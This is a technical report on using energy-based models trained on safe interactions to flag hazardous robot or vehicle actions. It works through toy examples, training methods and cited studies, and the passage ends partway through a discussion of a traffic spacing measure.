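# Energy-based models as risk estimators: learning from safe interactions to flag hazardous actions

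## What an energy-based model is and how it can score risk

An energy-based model (EBM) is a machine-learning model that gives every input a single number, called its energy. Training lowers the energy of inputs that resemble the training data and raises the energy of others. Researchers have used EBMs to recognise faces, generate images and detect attacks on computer networks. EBMs can also estimate risk. Developers can train one on interactions that ended without harm, then treat high energy as a warning that a machine is about to do something unlike anything in those interactions.

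The reason to learn from safe interactions is that data on hazards is scarce. Hazards are rare and varied, and recording them is expensive and sometimes injures people, whereas data on safe interactions accumulates quickly. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) estimates that an automated vehicle as safe as a human driver would cover about a hundred million miles for each fatal crash. The paper also shows how this rarity affects learning. If only a share ρ of the data carries any information about safety, then under a simplifying independence assumption, a training signal computed from all the data has at least 1/ρ times the variance of one computed from the critical events alone. If one event in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large.

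Their first suggested remedy is to train only on critical events, which someone has to find and label. These events must include near-misses as well as crashes. Labelling them takes a lot of work. In robotics, for example, the risk classifier in *WAtcher* (2026) learns from recorded hazardous events, with one label for each short sequence of commands and further labels for the individual commands inside the hazardous interval.

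Jiao (2026), in *Proactive Collision Risk Quantification in Multi-directional Traffic Interactions*, argues instead that we can learn more about collision risk from interactions without a collision than from collisions. Jiao's reason is that no hard boundary separates a safe interaction from a conflict, so a model of everyday spacing between road users can extrapolate to the extremes. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) likewise treats every conflict as the extreme end of a range of safe interactions. This is plausible for hazards that depend on something that varies in everyday behavior, such as distance or speed. It is less plausible for a hazard with no mild version, such as a metal bowl in a microwave. There the safe data contain no trend to extrapolate, so a model can detect only that the action is unfamiliar, and unfamiliar actions are not necessarily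 dangerous. Even in traffic, *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) notes, such scores are not directly calibrated against observed collisions.

A separate check is useful because the system that chooses the actions may not hold back when it should. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) tested thirteen robot control models on hazardous scenes in which the right response was to refuse or stay still. Under the strictest criterion, ten model families produced an unsafe action every time. That criterion is severe, and the test examined predicted movements offline, but the results suggest that such models should not be the final safeguard.

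### States, actions and energies

Let s be the state, meaning what the robot has measured about its situation, and let a be an action it might take. A policy is the system that chooses a based on s. An energy function E takes a state, an action or both, and returns one number.

*A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) describes energy as a measure of compatibility that is small when two things go together and large when they don't. It distinguishes the questions such a function can answer, two of which are easy to confuse here. The first is which action to choose. If a robot must choose between steering left, steering right and going straight, the correct choice needs the lowest energy, and the other values hardly matter. The second is whether a particular action is compatible with a particular state, which is what a risk check has to determine. The check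 compares the energy with a threshold, so a function that steers the robot perfectly well could still be useless for flagging hazards if its energy doesn't keep rising as actions become less like the data.

The standard way to connect energies with probabilities is the Gibbs distribution, borrowed from statistical physics:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx

Here x is whatever the model scores. Each extra unit of energy divides the probability density by about 2.7. Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(−E) over all possible inputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* (Song and Kingma, 2021) explains that this lets the designer use almost any neural network for E, provided that the integral is finite. However, Z is usually impossible to compute because there are too many possible inputs, and even a grid with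 100 points along each of 20 dimensions has 10^40 points.

For a warning system this matters less than one might expect. Z is the same number for every x, so it cancels when one compares two inputs:

p(x₁) / p(x₂) = exp(E(x₂) − E(x₁))

Thresholding also works without knowing Z. Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Structured Energy Based Models for Anomaly Detection*, use the fact that the density is below a level p₀ exactly when the energy is above −log p₀ − log Z. Since that expression is a constant, one can set a threshold on the energy directly.

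A single energy has no meaning on its own, because adding 100 to every energy changes Z but leaves the density unchanged. An engineer can interpret an energy of 8 only by comparing it with the energies of ordinary inputs under the same model. LeCun and colleagues call energies uncalibrated for this reason, and they warn that two separately trained models may not share a scale. A threshold that works for one robot's model therefore can't be reused for another's without checking it against that model's energies.

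### A robot passing a person

Take a robot that passes a person at a distance of 1 m. Suppose that in its record of safe passes the speeds follow a bell curve with mean 0.6 m/s and standard deviation 0.15 m/s. Up to a constant, the energy of a speed v is then

E(v) = (v − 0.6)² / 0.045

where 0.045 is twice the variance.

| Speed (m/s) | Standard deviations from the mean | Energy | Density relative to 0.6 m/s |
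|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 1.05 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.011 |
| 1.2 | 4 | 8 | 0.0003 |

At 1.2 m/s, a brisk walking pace, the energy is 0.36 / 0.045 = 8, and the density is about 3,000 times lower than at 0.6 m/s. We can calculate this ratio without knowing Z.

In this one-variable model, Z is easy to compute and equals 0.15 × √(2π), or about 0.376. The toy model is therefore also a normalised density model, with negative log-likelihood E(v) − 0.98. This report uses "density score" for the negative log-likelihood of a normalised model, or a close substitute, when it is used as an energy. It distinguishes density scores from other energies because much of the evidence on learning from safe data comes from normalised models, including Jiao's traffic model. Normalised models have a known Z but allow less freedom in design.

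### Scoring the action or the whole situation

The toy energy scores only the speed, in one fixed situation (one person, 1 m away). A real robot meets many situations, and its designers have to decide what should count as unusual.

A joint energy E(s, a) scores the state and the action together. A conditional energy, written E(a | s), scores the action given the state. The rules of probability connect them:

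−log p(s, a) = −log p(s) − log p(a | s)

The joint score E(s, a) is thus the strangeness of the situation plus the strangeness of the action in that situation. Summing exp(−E(s, a)) over all actions and taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy E(s), which scores the state alone. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) describes this calculation for image classifiers, with labels in place of actions. Subtracting the free energy from the joint score gives the conditional energy, E(s, a) − E(s), which measures how strange the action is in that situation.

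Suppose one recorded pass in a thousand involves a person in a wheelchair, and the safe speeds are the same as for everyone else. Relative to an ordinary pass at 0.6 m/s, passing the wheelchair user at that speed has a joint energy of about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000, and a conditional energy of 0. With a threshold of 6, the joint model would stop the robot during this safe pass, and slowing down wouldn't help because the energy would be above the threshold at every speed. The conditional model would allow the pass but still flag one at 1.2 m/s.

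However, a conditional energy doesn't show whether a state is new. If the robot meets a person lying on the floor and the data contains no such case, the conditional energy still gives a number for 0.6 m/s, but that number is an extrapolation. A joint energy includes a term for the state, which ought to rise in this case. That term can also hide the risk of an action. If it varies by 20 units between ordinary rooms, a rise of 8 for a reckless speed is hard to detect. Keeping separate scores for the state and the action seems sensible where resources allow.

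For a conditional energy, the partition function sums over actions only, so each state has its own constant Z(s). Comparing two actions in the same state does not require Z(s), but applying one threshold across all states requires computing Z(s) and correcting for it. A network trained only to rank actions within a state can add an arbitrary offset to each state's energies without changing any conditional probability. Computing Z(s) is quite feasible when the action is a single speed, but much less so when it is a long sequence of joint movements.

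Some published energy functions score only the state, not the action. *Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such a score to decide when an experienced "teacher" policy should advise a learner. The score tracks how often the teacher visited similar states, so it measures how familiar the situation is, not whether the next action is a good one. Its sign is also reversed, with high energy for familiar states. Liu and colleagues also flip the sign when they apply their threshold, so readers need to check each paper's convention. In what follows, low energy always means "like the training data".

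### Energies that are not learned from data

The learned energy is different from physical energy, which matters to safety because the severity of a collision depends on how much energy it releases. A robot moving at 1.2 m/s has four times the kinetic energy it has at 0.6 m/s, and a robot standing still has none. In the passing example, however, standing still and moving at 1.2 m/s both have a learned energy of 8, because the safe record contains hardly any passes at either speed.

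The other namesake is closer and causes more confusion. It comes from safe control, the branch of robotics that tries to guarantee that a machine never enters a forbidden state, where engineers have long designed "energy functions" by hand. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024) describes the common recipe, which is to give safe states low energy and then build a controller that always brings the energy down. For collision avoidance, one might start with the minimum permitted distance minus the actual distance, which is positive exactly when the robot is too close. But a fast robot can be at a permitted distance and already unable to stop, so the designer adds terms such as closing speed to give high energy to states that inevitably lead to a collision too.

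In safe control, a person defines the energy function, which makes possible a guarantee that a learned energy does not offer. Zhao and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions about the robot's motion, that a robot which starts inside a certain safe region stays there, and they report zero violations in a simulated benchmark. The proof requires someone to define danger, which is easy for distances to obstacles but not for handling a frail person's arm. An EBM trained on safe interactions needs only examples, not a definition. However, a low learned energy means only that the data contained many similar cases, whereas low energy in safe control means that a person has declared the state safe.

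Urain (2023) connects the two traditions by comparing hand-made potential fields with energy policies. A potential field adds one recommended action for reaching the goal to another for avoiding the obstacle. An energy policy instead treats each recommendation as a probability distribution and multiplies the distributions. Multiplying densities amounts to adding energies, so the robot favours actions that serve both aims.

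### From a general framework to anomaly detection

The mathematics was in use before the name became popular. Boltzmann machines, which are neural networks with an explicit energy over their units, came well before the work of LeCun's laboratory at New York University. The laboratory's project page, CBLL's *Energy-Based Models*, dates that work from September 2003. The 2006 tutorial then described many existing methods in one framework. It dealt mainly with prediction and covered detection as one of several uses. Much later, LeCun put energies at the centre of a proposed architecture for autonomous agents.

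Anomaly detection researchers took up the idea in earnest over the following decade. According to *Detection of Unknown Anomalies in Streaming Videos with Generative Energy-based Boltzmann Models* (2018), most of the early detectors used shallow networks, typically restricted Boltzmann machines with one visible and one hidden layer. Zhai and colleagues replaced these with deep networks suited to tables, sequences and images, and reported results that matched or beat the competing methods. They also compared the energy with a popular alternative, reconstruction error, which measures how badly a network reproduces its input. In their model, that error equals the squared steepness of the energy surface. An odd input exactly at a peak of that surface, where the slope is zero, would have a high energy and almost no reconstruction error, so only the energy would reveal it. Zhai and colleagues expect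 such cases to be rare when inputs have many dimensions.

Liu and colleagues showed in 2020 how to compute an energy from an ordinary image classifier without retraining it. They set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, then measured how many unfamiliar images were also accepted. Averaged over six sets of unfamiliar images, the classifier's usual confidence score accepted 51%, while the energy still accepted 33%.

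More recent results are similarly mixed. Niimi (2026), in *Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection*, trained a deep Boltzmann machine on normal records only and tested it against eight other detectors. On network attacks, it narrowly beat the best of them, a reconstruction-based autoencoder. On bank marketing data, where the "anomalies" were customers who accepted the offer, the two were statistically tied at about 0.71 and 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Combining them reached 0.745. Niimi therefore recommends using energy alongside reconstruction error, not as a replacement for it.

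### From energy to intervention

None of these detectors had to stop a moving machine. To do that, the method needs safe data, an energy function, a threshold and an intervention. The data include only recorded interactions that ended without harm. The energy function learns from them and scores each action the policy proposes. The threshold turns the score into a decision, and the intervention acts on it. In the simplest case, the intervention is a veto, which prevents the robot from executing the action, followed by a fallback such as stopping or asking a person.

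For the passing robot, any threshold between 2 and 8 would allow 0.75 m/s and veto 1.2 m/s. How often the robot interrupts a harmless pass depends on the threshold chosen within that range. But if the log contains many passes at 1.2 m/s that went well only because the person happened not to step sideways, training will lower the energy at that speed, and no threshold will veto those passes without also stopping ordinary ones.

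## Training the energy function on safe interactions

Training starts from a log of interactions. Whether that log includes lucky passes at 1.2 m/s depends on what each record contains and how someone decided the interaction was safe.

### Records and their certification

One record for the passing robot could hold the observation (a person 1 m away, walking towards the robot), the action (0.6 m/s), the context (a narrow corridor, a tray of hot soup) and the motion of everyone nearby over the next few seconds. An energy function can respond only to what the records contain. If the log omits the tray, the model pools passes with and without soup, and 0.9 m/s gets the same energy in both cases. If the person avoided harm by jumping aside, only a record of their motion would show that.

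The cheapest way to certify records is by outcome, which means keeping every interaction that ended without a reported injury or collision. This removes surprisingly little. Let r(x) be the chance that an interaction x ends in harm. The density of x among the harmless interactions is then proportional to p(x)(1 − r(x)), so

E_safe(x) = E_all(x) − log(1 − r(x)) + constant

If passing at 1.2 m/s hurts someone once in 500 passes, filtering out the harmful pass leaves the other 499 in the data and raises the energy of that speed by only 0.002. Even for an action that causes harm half the time, the increase is only 0.69. The learned energy therefore flags dangerous actions almost entirely because the people or robots in the log rarely took them, and deleting the accidents adds very little.

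Developers can filter more strictly by deleting every record in which the robot came close to someone at speed, but then they have to define danger, which learning from examples was supposed to make unnecessary. They might also pay reviewers to watch the recordings, which brings back the labelling costs. A compromise is to train a first model, review only the records with the highest energy, delete the near-misses among them and train again. This can catch isolated near-misses but not frequent ones, because the model has already learned to give those low energy.

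Suppose that some near-misses stay in the log, with speeds centred on 1.2 m/s and the same spread as ordinary passes. The energy at 1.2 m/s then falls quickly as their share grows:

| Share of near-misses in the data | Energy at 1.2 m/s, relative to 0.6 m/s |
|---|---|
| none | 8.0 |
| 0.1% | 6.6 |
| 1% | 4.6 |
| 5% | 2.9 |

With a threshold of 6, one near-miss per hundred records is enough for the robot to pass people at 1.2 m/s without a veto. Near-misses scattered over many speeds and distances have less effect, because each kind makes up only a small part of the data.

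### The gradient and why it has two parts

The standard way to train a probability model is maximum likelihood, which adjusts the network's weights, θ, to make the recorded data as probable as possible. For one record x,

log p_θ(x) = −E_θ(x) − log Z_θ

To improve the weights, training needs the gradient of this expression with respect to θ, written ∇. The first term is easy, since any neural network library can compute ∇E_θ(x). The second term involves the partition function, but its gradient turns into something more useful:

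∇ log Z_θ = (1/Z_θ) ∫ exp(−E_θ(x′)) · (−∇E_θ(x′)) dx′ = −∫ p_θ(x′) ∇E_θ(x′) dx′

The last step works because exp(−E_θ(x′))/Z_θ is the model's own probability density. The integral is therefore an average over inputs drawn from the model, and the whole gradient becomes

∇ log p_θ(x) = −∇E_θ(x) + average of ∇E_θ(x⁻), for x⁻ drawn from p_θ

Song and Kingma base their account of maximum-likelihood training on this formula. Each gradient step lowers the energy of the record and raises the energy of the model's samples, x⁻. Any input whose energy is raised during training is called a negative. When the samples resemble the data, these two changes cancel on average and training stops.

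Suppose the toy model starts training with its energy curve centred on μ = 0.8 m/s, while the recorded speeds average 0.6 m/s. The gradient with respect to μ is (2/0.045) × (average recorded speed − average sampled speed), or 44.4 × (0.6 − 0.8) = −8.9. Because the gradient is negative, training lowers μ until the model's samples also average 0.6 m/s.

Training needs the second part, log Z, even though the data contain only safe records, because it keeps the energy from falling everywhere else. The toy energy is (v − μ)²/(2σ²). If σ is fixed, minimizing the average energy of the records moves μ to 0.6 m/s, which is correct. If training can also change σ, the average energy falls towards zero as σ grows, and eventually every speed has an energy of about 0, including 12 m/s. The log Z term prevents this. In the toy model it equals log σ plus a constant, so it increases as the curve widens, and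 the total is smallest at the true spread of 0.15 m/s.

LeCun (2006) shows in tutorial slides that training a model only to lower the energy of correct answers can succeed or collapse. LeCun (2022), in *From Machine Learning to Autonomous Intelligence*, attributes the difference to the architecture. In a joint embedding, for instance, two networks turn the state and the action into lists of numbers, and the energy is the distance between the lists. If both networks learn to produce the same list for every input, the energy is always zero, and a risk check built on the model would approve every action.

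Most training methods therefore raise the energy at some points, but they differ in which points and by how much (LeCun, 2006).

### Langevin sampling and contrastive divergence

The gradient formula needs samples from the model. Langevin sampling produces them by starting at some input x⁰ and repeatedly moving it downhill in energy while adding noise:

xᵏ⁺¹ = xᵏ − (ε²/2) ∇ₓE_θ(xᵏ) + ε zᵏ

Here ε is the step size, zᵏ is fresh Gaussian noise and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input. Z again drops out. Under mild conditions, infinitely many, infinitely small steps would produce a true sample from the model.

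Long sampling chains make training too slow. Each step takes another pass through the network, so a chain of 50 steps takes 50 passes to produce one negative sample, and every update needs new negatives. Contrastive divergence saves time by starting each chain at a recorded data point and stopping after a few steps. Other versions continue old chains from one update to the next, or keep many old samples in a buffer and restart from those.

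This shortcut biases the samples. In the toy model with ε = 0.05, each step closes about 5.6% of the gap between the chain's average position and 0.6 m/s. After ten steps, a chain that started at 0.9 m/s has on average covered only 44% of the distance, so its position still largely reflects where it started. Song and Kingma warn that this bias can keep the model from capturing the data faithfully. *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy-Based Models* (2021) restores a part of the gradient that the usual procedure leaves out, and reports that training becomes more stable and can run for longer.

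Short chains also cause a problem for hazard detection. Suppose the untrained network happens to give low energy to 3 m/s. Chains that start from recorded speeds never reach 3 m/s, so training never raises the energy there. Yoon, Noh and colleagues (2023) make the same criticism of contrastive divergence and a related method in *Energy-Based Models for Anomaly Detection*. Keeping the chains near the data makes training much more stable, but the negatives cover too little of the input space, which limits the resulting models as anomaly detectors.

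### Noise-contrastive estimation

Noise-contrastive estimation avoids sampling chains by turning the problem into classification. The designer picks a noise distribution with a known density pₙ, such as a bell curve, and mixes samples from it with the data. If the mixture is half data and half noise, the probability that x came from the data is

p_θ(x) / (p_θ(x) + pₙ(x))

Training adjusts both E_θ and Z until this expression predicts the source of each example as well as possible. With a flexible enough network and enough data, the best classifier is the one whose p_θ equals the data density, so its energy is correct and Z needs no separate calculation.

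If the noise speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 2 m/s, a perfect classifier would give a speed of 0.6 m/s an 84% chance of being data and a speed of 1.2 m/s a chance of about 0.2%. At 3 m/s there is neither data nor noise, so the energy there depends on how the network extrapolates.

The method needs little computation per update, but its weakness is the choice of noise. Song and Kingma report that it works best when the noise is close to the data but not identical to it. Such noise is easy to generate when the data is a single speed, but randomly drawn values for twenty joint angles and velocities almost never resemble a real movement. The classifier can then separate noise from data perfectly using a crude feature, such as smoothness, and learns little about how safe movements differ from slightly abnormal ones.

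### Score matching

In statistics, the score of a distribution is the slope of its log density, which for an EBM equals −∇ₓE(x). Score matching fits this slope instead of the density, and Z drops out because it doesn't depend on x. The data's own slope is unknown, but integration by parts removes it from the objective, leaving an average over the data of

Σᵢ [ ½ (∂E/∂xᵢ)² − ∂²E/∂xᵢ² ]

(Song and Kingma print the second term with a plus sign, which is correct for the log density but not for the energy.) The expression is low when data points lie at the bottom of a valley, where the energy has zero slope and curves upwards. This is why the loss doesn't collapse to a flat energy, even though it uses no negatives. In the toy model, a completely flat energy scores 0, while the correct curve scores −22.

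The second derivatives take a lot of computation when inputs have many dimensions. Sliced score matching reduces this by checking slopes only along random directions. Denoising score matching avoids second derivatives by adding noise to each record and training the slope to point back to the original, but the model then learns the density of the noisy data. If the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.15 m/s, the same as the recorded speeds, the energy at 1.2 m/s is 4 instead of 8. Less noise brings the learned energy closer to the correct value but makes the training signal more erratic.

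Score matching also struggles to learn how common separate groups are relative to each other. Suppose the robot drives past in 90% of records and waits in 10%. The slopes of the energy within each group don't depend on this split, so if almost no records fall between the groups, the loss contains hardly any information about which is more common. The energy of waiting could easily come out 4.6 units too high, which would treat waiting as a hundred times rarer than it is. A single threshold for both groups would then veto harmless waiting. Song and Kingma describe a remedy from image generation, which is to train on several noise levels at once. Heavy noise makes the groups overlap, so the model can learn their relative sizes.

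### Margin losses with auxiliary outliers

If developers have some examples that are definitely unlike the safe data, they can give up on estimating a density and simply require a gap. For this purpose Liu and colleagues, who worked with image classifiers, add two penalties to the usual training loss:

average over safe data of max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + average over outliers of max(0, m_out − E(x))²

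Low energy means familiar here, so m_in is the lower of the two margins. If the margins are 1 and 5, a safe record with energy 0.5 contributes nothing to the loss, while an outlier with energy 3 contributes (5 − 3)² = 4, and training raises its energy. Liu and colleagues also tried a single penalty on the difference between the two energies. The difference stayed stable but the energies drifted, which would make a fixed threshold hard to use.

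A margin loss needs no sampling chains or partition function. Its main drawback is that it needs outliers for training. Image researchers can take them from large collections of scraped pictures, but there is no comparable supply of abnormal robot behavior, and collecting it on physical robots could be dangerous. The loss also stops changing an energy once it is on the right side of its margin. If two outliers with energies 6 and 9 are both past the margin, the difference between them may not mean anything. The energy can still be used to veto actions, but it doesn't reliably measure how abnormal they are.

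### Where the negatives lie

Except for score matching, these methods raise the energy only where they have negatives, so the position of the negatives largely determines where the alarm begins. Negatives far from the safe examples leave that boundary imprecise. If the negatives for the passing robot are all speeds between 5 and 10 m/s, the energy has to rise somewhere between ordinary speeds and 5 m/s, but no example indicates where. A pass at 2 m/s could easily get low energy.

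Negatives close to the recorded answer bring the opposite risk, that training raises the energy of safe actions. LeCun and colleagues recommend raising the energy of the "most offending incorrect answer", which is the incorrect answer with the lowest energy. When answers are continuous, they treat everything within a chosen distance of the recorded answer as correct. If a designer sets that distance to 0.1 m/s and the recorded speed is 0.6 m/s, a safe speed of 0.75 m/s counts as incorrect. Likewise, if negatives are recorded speeds plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 m/s, about 84% of them fall within the normal range of 0.3 to 0.9 m/s.

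Raising the energy of a safe action at 0.75 m/s may not matter if the data is dense, because other records at that speed will lower it again. But robot logs contain only some of the safe actions, and a tight boundary follows those. If a safe action is missing from the logs, training raises its energy without lowering it again, and the robot may later veto the action.

Yoon and colleagues try to place negatives between these extremes. They first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress each record into a short code and reconstruct it. To make a negative, they compress a real record, add noise to the code and decode the result. They then run a short Langevin chain on the code and another on the full input. Noise in the code changes several features together, much as real examples vary, whereas noise in the raw input mostly produces static. For the passing robot, such a negative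 might be a slightly faster pass with a slightly wider turn, which is more informative than random motor commands. Yoon and colleagues prove that under idealised conditions, including unlimited data, the energy converges to the right answer with any autoencoder. In practice, they found that the choice of autoencoder matters a great deal, so they combine several and vary the amount of noise.

### The Manifold-Constrained study

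*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to actions and their consequences. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed log, without new trials. One approach is to learn a model of how the world responds and train the policy in that model. The policy may then find actions whose results the model overestimates, such as a jump that works only in the simulation.

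Their energy E(s, a, s′) scores how plausible the next state s′ is after action a in state s. For each record in the log, they

1. compress the true next state with an autoencoder, to 5 numbers for a simulated one-legged hopper and 10 for the two other simulated robots;
2. add Gaussian noise to the code and move it with Langevin steps towards lower energy;
3. decode it and take further Langevin steps in the original state space, producing 20 negatives;
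4. train the energy to pick out the true next state from among the negatives.

While the policy trains on simulated rollouts, the model searches for a next state with low energy. If the lowest energy it finds is above a cut-off, the rollout ends. A separate penalty lowers an action's estimated value when several copies of the model give different estimates of how good its results would be.

Fang and colleagues tested whether energy indicates unreliable predictions by comparing it with the actual prediction error on held-out data for the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The correlation was 0.79, but this figure comes from only one dataset. The test set also deliberately included samples with injected noise as out-of-distribution cases. If these samples have both high energy and high error, the overall correlation can be strong even when energy is only weakly related to error among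 ordinary samples.

The training loss is another reason for caution, because it compares only next states that follow the same state and action. As with other conditional energies, the energies for each state-action pair can therefore have their own arbitrary offset, which a single cut-off doesn't account for. The correlation suggests that the energies were comparable enough on this dataset, but training didn't guarantee it. Fang and colleagues tuned the cut-off separately for each of twelve tasks, with values from −10 to 5. They suggest the 95th percentile of the training energies as a default.

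The policies did benefit, with the full method reaching a normalised return of 107.0 on the hopper's medium-quality dataset. The return fell to 98.7 with ordinary noise-based negatives, to 93.5 without the energy cut-off and to 69.3 without the penalty for disagreement. Removing the penalty lowered the return most in all three environments used for this comparison, so the cut-off helped but was not the main protection. Averaged over all twelve tasks, the method scored 80.8, barely above the best earlier method's 80.0. Training one energy model took five to seven hours on one graphics card, and predictions took five to six times as long as with an ordinary network.

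The study is relevant because it uses a learned energy to stop a process early, but it measures simulation errors, not harm. The two can differ, since a robot may be safe in an unusual pose that is hard to predict, or fall in a way that is easy to predict. The datasets were also not selected for safety. Some come from policies that act at random, and a hopper acting at random often falls, so an energy function trained on that data could well assign low energy to falls. To use the method as a risk check, developers would have to train it on records certified as safe and test the energy against hazardous outcomes.

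### Density scores without negatives

A normalising flow avoids negatives because of how it is built. It is an invertible network f that turns each data point into a point z = f(x), trained so that the resulting points follow a standard bell curve. The density score follows from the change-of-variables rule:

−log p(x) = −log p₀(f(x)) − log |det ∂f/∂x|

where p₀ is the bell curve's density and the determinant measures how much f stretches or squeezes space near x. For the recorded speeds, f(v) = (v − 0.6)/0.15 does the job exactly, and the formula gives E(v) − 0.98, the negative log-likelihood of the toy model.

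Training only has to lower this score on the data. The score can't collapse to a flat function because the total probability is always one, so making some speeds more probable makes others less probable. The determinant accounts for this, replacing the log Z and negatives used in an EBM. Using the determinant this way requires invertible layers whose determinants are quick to compute. If the data contain near-misses, training lowers the flow's score on them, just as it lowers an EBM's energy.

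Flow matching relaxes the restriction on layers. Training picks a random noise point x₀ and a real record x₁, then a point part of the way along the straight line between them. At that point, the network learns to predict the direction x₁ − x₀. The noise points serve only as starting places, so training doesn't raise any score there. After training, following the predicted directions carries noise to realistic data, and following them backwards carries a new action back to noise. Adding up how much the path spreads or contracts gives the density score. This takes many passes through the network per action, so a robot that must decide within milliseconds may need a faster approximation. FAIL-Detect, a failure detector for robots trained only on successful runs, uses a flow of this kind.

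Flows have trouble modeling separate groups of safe behavior. Suppose the log contains passes to the left and right of a person, but none through the middle. A flow models both groups by smoothly deforming a single bell curve. To separate them completely, it would have to stretch space without limit along the gap, so a thin strip of density usually remains between them, covering paths that run straight into the person. An EBM can assign high energy to those paths, provided that some of its negative samples fall in the gap.

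## When high energy means danger and when it only means unusual

For the passing robot, standing still and passing at 1.2 m/s have the same energy, 8. With a threshold of 6, the robot could neither hurry past the person nor wait for them. Both speeds are rare because the robot's operators avoided 1.2 m/s, which looked dangerous, and standing still, which kept the robot from delivering soup. The energy depends only on how rare each speed is, regardless of the reason.

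A designer who notices this problem can add records of the robot waiting, but has to know already that waiting is safe. As with the near-misses, a 1% share of the records is enough to lower the energy to 4.6 and remove the veto.

The opposite error, giving low energy to a hazardous action, is harder to notice. Suppose the robot cuts a blind corner on every trip, and one trip in 20,000 ends with it hitting someone coming the other way. After 5,000 trips, there is still a 78% chance that it has hit no one. In that case the log records every trip as safe, and the model gives cutting the corner about the lowest energy of anything the robot does. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* raises both objections to risk scores learned from ordinary driving, since some rare states are harmless and some common ones are hazardous.

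### The term that a plain energy leaves out

Bayes' rule shows when energy ranks risk correctly. Let π be the share of safe cases among everything the robot might do, and let p_hazard(x) be the density of x among the hazardous cases. If the safe cases follow the learned model, their density is exp(−E(x))/Z, and

log-odds of hazard = log((1 − π)/π) + log p_hazard(x) + E(x) + log Z

The terms with π and Z are the same for every x, at least for a joint energy, so the ranking depends on E(x) + log p_hazard(x). Safe-only data contain no information about p_hazard. If hazards are spread evenly, p_hazard is constant and energy alone ranks every action correctly.

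Energy can also rank actions correctly by risk when hazards are distributed somewhat unevenly among them. An action with 5 more units of energy than another is still riskier unless the other is more than 148 times (e⁵) as common among hazards. Standing still and passing at 1.2 m/s have equal energies, so whichever is more common among hazards is riskier.

The table below shows the probability of hazard at four speeds if one case in a thousand is hazardous. The hazardous cases are spread evenly between 0 and 2 m/s in one column and are mostly fast in the other, with a mean speed of 1.2 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s.

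| Speed (m/s) | Energy | Hazards spread evenly | Hazards mostly fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 36% | 0.05% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.02% | 0.007% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.14% | 0.22% |
| 1.2 | 8 | 36% | 60% |

The energies are identical in both columns. The choice of hazard density changes the answer by less than a factor of two at 1.2 m/s, but by a factor of about 700 for standing still.

An even spread of hazards is implausible if they come from the same behavior as the log. Let r(x) again be the chance that x ends in harm. Among the harmful cases, the density of x is proportional to how often the robot does x, times r(x). Among the safe cases, it is proportional to the same frequency times 1 − r(x). When we divide the first by the second, the frequency cancels, and the log-odds are log(r(x)/(1 − r(x))). For the blind corner they are −9.9, whether the robot cuts it every day or once a year.

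So energy indicates risk only if rarity and danger are linked in some other way. One possible link is a fault, where the robot mostly behaves as it did in the log but a bug occasionally makes it do something arbitrary. The hazards are then scattered, and an even spread is a reasonable approximation. Another possible link is caution. If the people who produced the log avoided dangerous actions, those actions are rare because they are dangerous, and r(x) tends to rise with energy. This second link fails for standing still, which people avoided for a different reason, and for cutting the corner, because nobody recognised the danger.

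Noise-contrastive estimation, which trains a classifier to separate data from noise, makes the same assumption less obviously. With equal amounts of data and noise, the classifier's log-odds that x is noise are log pₙ(x) + E(x) + log Z, which is the hazard formula with noise in place of hazards. With the evenly spread noise from the earlier example, the odds at 1.2 m/s are about 560 to 1 in favour of noise. Multiplying by one hazard per 999 safe cases gives the 36% in the table. A designer who uses the classifier's output as a risk score therefore assumes, perhaps without intending to, that hazards are distributed like the noise. Noise made up only of speeds above 0.6 m/s would be a better guess here, because the classifier would then treat slow speeds as safe. The energy alone doesn't include this guess, since with enough data it is the same for any noise that covers the range.

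### Spacing between road users

The best reason to expect rare behavior to be dangerous is probably that people are cautious. Traffic is a good place to test this, because drivers keep their distance to avoid collisions. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2026) use this caution to build the Generalised Surrogate Safety Measure (GSSM) in *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*). A surrogate safety measure is a number that stands in for collision risk. The best-known one is time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing.

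GSSM learns how much space road users normally leave in a given context. The context X includes their speeds and the direction from one to the other, and some versions add the weather, the lighting, the road surface and the last 2.5 seconds of motion. A neural network takes X and returns the two parameters of a lognormal distribution for the spacing s, so the logarithm of s follows a bell curve. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of ordinary spacings, plus a penalty for giving similar contexts very different distributions. GSSM is therefore a normalised density model, and its training requires no negative examples or crashes.

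If GSSM simply used the negative log-likelihood as its risk score, it would share the passing robot's problem. Take an invented context in which the median gap is 20 m and the logarithm of the gap has a standard deviation of 0.5:

| Gap | Density score | Share of ordinary gaps that are larger | GSSM score, M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 m | 6.5 | 99.9% | 2.84 |
| 20 m | 3.2 | 50% | 0 |
| 94 m | 9.5 | 0.1% | −1.0 |

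By the density score, the most alarming of these drivers is the one who stays 94 m away. To avoid this, Jiao and colleagues assume that within the same context, less spacing always means more risk. The score then needs only one tail of the distribution:

M = log₁₀[ ln 0.5 / ln Pr(S > s | X) ]

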